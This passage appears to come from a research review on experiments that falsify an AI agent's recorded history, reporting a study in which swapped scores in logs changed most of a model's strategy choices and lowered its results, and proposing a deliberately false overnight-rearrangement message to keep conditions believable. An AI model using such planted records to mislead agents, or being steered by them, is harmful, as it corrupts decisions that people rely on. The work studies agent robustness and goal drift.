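Some conditions would contain a contradiction, such as a record of buying oil companies next to a portfolio of solar ones. Such a mismatch can itself change behavior, as Pakhomov and colleagues found when they cleaned an agent's history but left its error in the environment. One remedy is to tell the agent in every condition that another manager rearranged the portfolio overnight. The message would be false in all the simulated histories, but it would be the same in each and would make any portfolio believable.

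In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out part of such a design. They held the task and environment fixed and changed one relationship within the history at a time. For example, if an agent's log records a score of 0.9 for strategy A and 0.1 for strategy B, the researchers could swap the scores, move each strategy and its score to a different place in the log, or rename the strategies throughout. Only swapping the scores changes which strategy appears to work better.

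After reading 24 such records, GPT-6 Astra chose among four strategies for selecting data for a classification task. Reassigning the scores changed about 81% of its decisions, after subtracting the disagreement between identical requests. Moving intact records or consistently renaming the strategies changed no decisions. With both the original and the reassigned scores, the model always chose the strategy with the highest average score in the log.

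The false scores also affected longer tasks. In one, the agent read the results of eight earlier trials, ran three experiments of its own and submitted a final configuration. Reassigning the scores of the earlier trials lowered its average result on held-out data from 0.618 to 0.359, even though its own experiments gave it accurate measurements. In code debugging, the same change altered its first choice of patch far more often than its final one, and the average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

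Xu and colleagues never varied the instructed goal, so their experiment can't show whether a history can replace that goal. It does add a fifth explanation for a changed outcome, that the agent is pursuing the same goal with false beliefs. In the trading simulation, an experimenter could test for this by giving clean stocks high returns in the recorded history. An agent that then bought clean stocks might appear to have drifted toward the emissions goal while still trying to maximize profits.
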